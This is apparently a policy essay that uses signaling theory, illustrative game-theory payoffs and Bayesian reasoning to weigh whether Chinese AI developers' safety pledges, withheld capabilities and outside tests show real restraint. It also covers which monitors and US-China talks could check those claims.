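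CSET counts a public commitment to test AI models as tying hands, so the Seoul commitments and the Chinese industry pledge would both be costly signals. But a promise ties a company's hands only if somebody will punish the company for breaking it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu still didn't have the safety framework it had promised. By then investors valued the company at about nine times what it was worth at its January listing, so they can't have been very concerned about the broken promise.

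A published policy constrains a company a little more than a pledge does, because specific conditions make a breach easier to spot. DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights has such conditions for its levels and its committee, but not for its red lines.

A developer that withholds a capability gives up any revenue from it, as Moonshot can't sell hacking skill that it left out of its model. If an outside tester is free to publish, a test is a low risk for a developer that expects a good result and a high risk for one that expects a bad result. Agreeing to such a test is therefore evidence that the developer expects to do well.

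A developer may care about safety but lack the resources to demonstrate it. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, several people told Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). The complaint is convenient, but if it is even partly true, a missing test doesn't prove that a developer is indifferent to safety.

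Observers also differ in which signals they believe. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament. Tying hands and sinking costs both affected how resolved the members thought a sender was, but members with different views on foreign policy differed in how credible they found the signals. The experiment was about resolve in foreign policy, not AI safety, but a similar effect might explain why Thorbecke and a China hawk can draw different conclusions from the same withheld model.

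### When a rival's promise matters

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose America and China each decide whether to restrain or race, without seeing what the other does. America's payoff is 4 if both restrain, 2 if both race, 0 if it restrains alone and 3 if it races alone. Let *p* be the probability that China restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to America on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals *p* + 2. Restraint pays when

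4*p* > *p* + 2, or equivalently *p* > 2/3.

With these payoffs, evidence about Chinese intentions matters a great deal, because it could move *p* across the two-thirds threshold. But a pledge alone is weak evidence. If China's payoffs are the same, even a Chinese developer that plans to race has a reason to promise restraint, because it would rather race alone (3) than against America (2). The hunter who stays at home has no such reason to mislead the others.

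If America's payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the expected payoff from racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Restraint is then better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if America were certain that China would restrain, it would get 5 by racing and only 4 by restraining, so a Chinese pledge would be irrelevant, however sincere.

The two camps may therefore disagree about how much a lone lead is worth, even when they seem to be arguing about whether Zhipu can be trusted. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will secure its values permanently may well choose 5 or more, while someone who thinks the winner could lose control of its own AI would choose a lower number, perhaps below 3. Chinese safety documents offer almost no evidence about how much a lone lead is worth.

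The result also changes if China can see what America does and respond. The earlier formula, *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*), covers this case, where *p* is the chance that China matches American restraint. *G* and *L* are both 2, so restraint is the better choice for America when *p* is above one-half. Whether racing alone would have been worth 3 or 5 makes no difference, because America never gets to race alone here.

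If China also valued racing alone at 5, it would not match American restraint in a single round. If the choice came up every year, though, China could get 4 every year by cooperating, or 5 in the first year and 2 in every later year because America would stop cooperating too. Cooperating is better if China values each year more than a third as much as the year before. But this holds only if the choice keeps coming up, and those who believe one side can win the race outright think it might not.

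### What each piece of evidence adds

Suppose an American official accepts the first set of payoffs and initially estimates a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a Chinese rival will show restraint if America does. After each new observation, the official multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it if the rival will show restraint, divided by the chance of seeing it if the rival won't. These chances are also illustrative.

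| What the rival does | Chance if it will restrain | Chance if it won't | Official's estimate afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a pledge | 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Withholds a capability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 66% |
| Publishes an outside test | 0.6 | 0.3 | 79% |

The signature barely matters, because most companies would sign whether or not they would restrain themselves. Without it, the withheld capability and the outside test would still have brought the estimate to 75 percent. The withheld capability matters most, because in this example a rival that won't restrain itself rarely withholds one. Even so, the official's estimate stays just short of the required two-thirds until the outside test result is in.

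A published policy is probably stronger evidence than a signed pledge and weaker evidence than an outside test. If 60 percent of the developers that will show restraint would publish a policy, and 40 percent of those that won't would also publish one, the policy alone would raise the estimated chance of restraint from 20 to 27 percent.

The calculation assumes that the observations are independent once we know whether the rival will restrain itself, but they may have a common cause. If an official in Beijing told a company both to withhold a capability and to pay for a test, the test would add no evidence and the estimate would stay at 66 percent. The planned AI law or the export controls on hacking tools could likewise be a common cause of several companies' actions.

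The likelihoods are also open to dispute. A supporter of the competition argument could say that 0.1 is far too low a probability that a rival that won't restrain itself would withhold a capability, because companies also do this for revenue, publicity or legal reasons. Replacing 0.1 with 0.4 lowers the estimate to 33 percent after the withheld capability and 49 percent after the outside test, so the same three observations leave the official well short of two-thirds.

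We can check the example roughly against the nine leading Chinese developers. It implies that 74 percent would sign a pledge, and seven of the nine (78 percent) signed the Chinese one. It also implies that 20 percent would withhold a capability, but three of the nine (33 percent) restricted a model in 2026. Nine is a very small sample, but the higher figure suggests either that more developers are willing to restrain themselves than the official assumed, or that withholding something is easier for unwilling developers than the assumed probability of 0.1 implies.

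A larger problem is that "restrain" can mean different things. A developer could be very likely to limit a release, as these three did, but very unlikely to slow development. We also can't learn much from the fact that no Chinese developer has announced a slowdown. America hasn't paused, so a developer that would hold back only if America did has had no reason to announce one.

The official also faces more than one rival. If each of the nine had a 79 percent chance of holding back, and they decided independently, the chance that all nine would hold back is 12 percent. They probably wouldn't decide independently, since Beijing could restrain them all or push them all forward. America might also need only the strongest two or three to hold back.

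### Observations that would separate the camps

A test is useful if the two camps expect different results from it. Supporters of the competition argument expect Chinese developers to stop taking precautions when they become expensive, while the other camp expects at least some developers to continue.

| Observation | If the competition argument is right | If Chinese developers would restrain |
|---|---|---|
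| A release stopped under a published threshold, at commercial cost | The developer releases the model or changes the threshold once a rival sells something similar | It keeps the model back and explains which threshold applied |
| Outside testers free to publish | Developers allow this only for older or weaker models | They allow it for their best models, before release |
| Prompt incident reports | News comes late, through leaks or foreign researchers | Developers report within days, even when the facts are embarrassing |
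| Limits on internal use | Developers use a new model for AI research at once | They wait until they have tested it |
| Regulators acting on a breach | Regulators punish political content and little else | They block or delay a launch over a missed safety test |

The commercial cost in the first row matters because a company loses little by withholding a model that nobody would have bought. The published threshold matters too, because without one outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a business decision that a company later describes as safety.

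DeepSeek's terms for the test of V4 Pro already meet half of the second condition. We would learn more if a developer accepted the same terms for a frontier model it hadn't yet released.

A company's limits on its own use of a model are the best test of whether it would slow down, because a model that only its researchers can use may still speed up their work. So far the signs favor the argument that America cannot slow down, since Tencent and MiniMax both advertise their models' progress toward improving themselves. A developer might use its new model less because it is short of chips, so it would need to announce the limit and the reason in advance for the limit to count as evidence of restraint.

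The last test is hard to apply because there are few rules to breach. In an interview excerpted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the law professor Zhang Linghan says that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Regulators can't punish a company for skipping a bioweapons test that no rule requires. If the planned AI law includes such a rule, its first year in force will give some evidence of whether regulators enforce it.

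### Who could check

Concordia AI runs the most relevant AI risk monitoring platform inside China. It tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. As Concordia explains in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent verification, and one-off outside tests don't track changes over time.

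In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of its monitoring platform in July, and in August reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform could show whether a company that claims to have reduced a dangerous ability did so, but not whether the company delayed a training run. DeepSeek, one of the developers Concordia AI monitors, also paid it for the V4 Pro test.

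CAICT has better connections to the industry but publishes less. Registration for its 2026 evaluations is voluntary, so a company with a worrying model can choose not to register. CAICT tests registered companies' models in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes results. The tests cover coding models, agents and AI smartphones, among other things.

Such results can leave out even which model was tested. In July 2025 CAICT published evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding, points out that most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous. In one case, CAICT wrote that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output had risen by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it, but the report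 doesn't name the model, so an American deciding which company to trust could not tell whose it was.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory may have the most technical skill. But as Paul Triolo writes in the report by Graylin and colleagues, there is little public evidence that it can legally demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu. The lab also builds its own models, so it would be examining its competitors.

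Foreign government testers can download an open model's weights, so they can test it without permission and retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that a joint American and British evaluation put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind American frontier models. A Chinese developer that withholds its weights for safety therefore makes itself harder for foreigners to check. It could give the testers private access, but Beijing might object.

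### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Official talks could eventually provide checks that no company or laboratory can. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue, ending a freeze of about two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in late September that officials had held the first session. That week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

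Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the talks didn't list that subject. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what would follow a warning. Nobody outside the governments therefore knows whether they would have to report an event like the break-in at Hugging Face.

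An incident channel could help with the third test in the table, since prompt and embarrassing warnings from Beijing would be hard to reconcile with the strong form of the competition argument. But silence could mean that nothing had happened, that a company had hidden an accident from its own government, or that officials had decided not to pass on the news.

People who follow the talks disagree about how much to ask of them. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls, which he thinks could change Beijing's calculations. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practice, with no negotiation over export controls and no arms-control-style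 deal. Such an exchange might improve both countries' tests, but neither side would learn from it whether the other had slowed down.

Graylin would go further and have both countries adopt a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that each recognizes. His precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the American and Soviet navies used although they expected to remain adversaries. Skeptics reply that Beijing gives up little by making overtures on AI, and Graylin thinks they are right about its motives. But he argues that an arrangement is worth having if it gives each side something new to check, however little a side gives up by offering it. That seems right, because the results of shared tests could reveal a lot even if the offer to share them reveals little about intentions.

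The November summit in Shenzhen brought no such arrangement. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). When Bessent described the two leaders' agreement on military AI, he didn't mention a way to verify compliance. Their next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

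### What nobody can see

Independent monitors and foreign testers can examine only the models that developers release or choose to share. Nobody outside MiniMax would know about its code-breaking research model if the company hadn't announced it. An incident channel has a similar limit, because each government decides what to report through it.

Computing power is harder to hide than a model. Graylin reports that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on advanced international chips, which they use through partners abroad. The owners of the data centers could notice if a customer's training dropped sharply, and CSET lists tools that account for chip use among the signals with installment costs. But in November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers. If the restrictions work, more training will move to Chinese chips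 inside China, where foreigners can see much less of it. The military, which no company's pledge would bind, could run a project there from the start.
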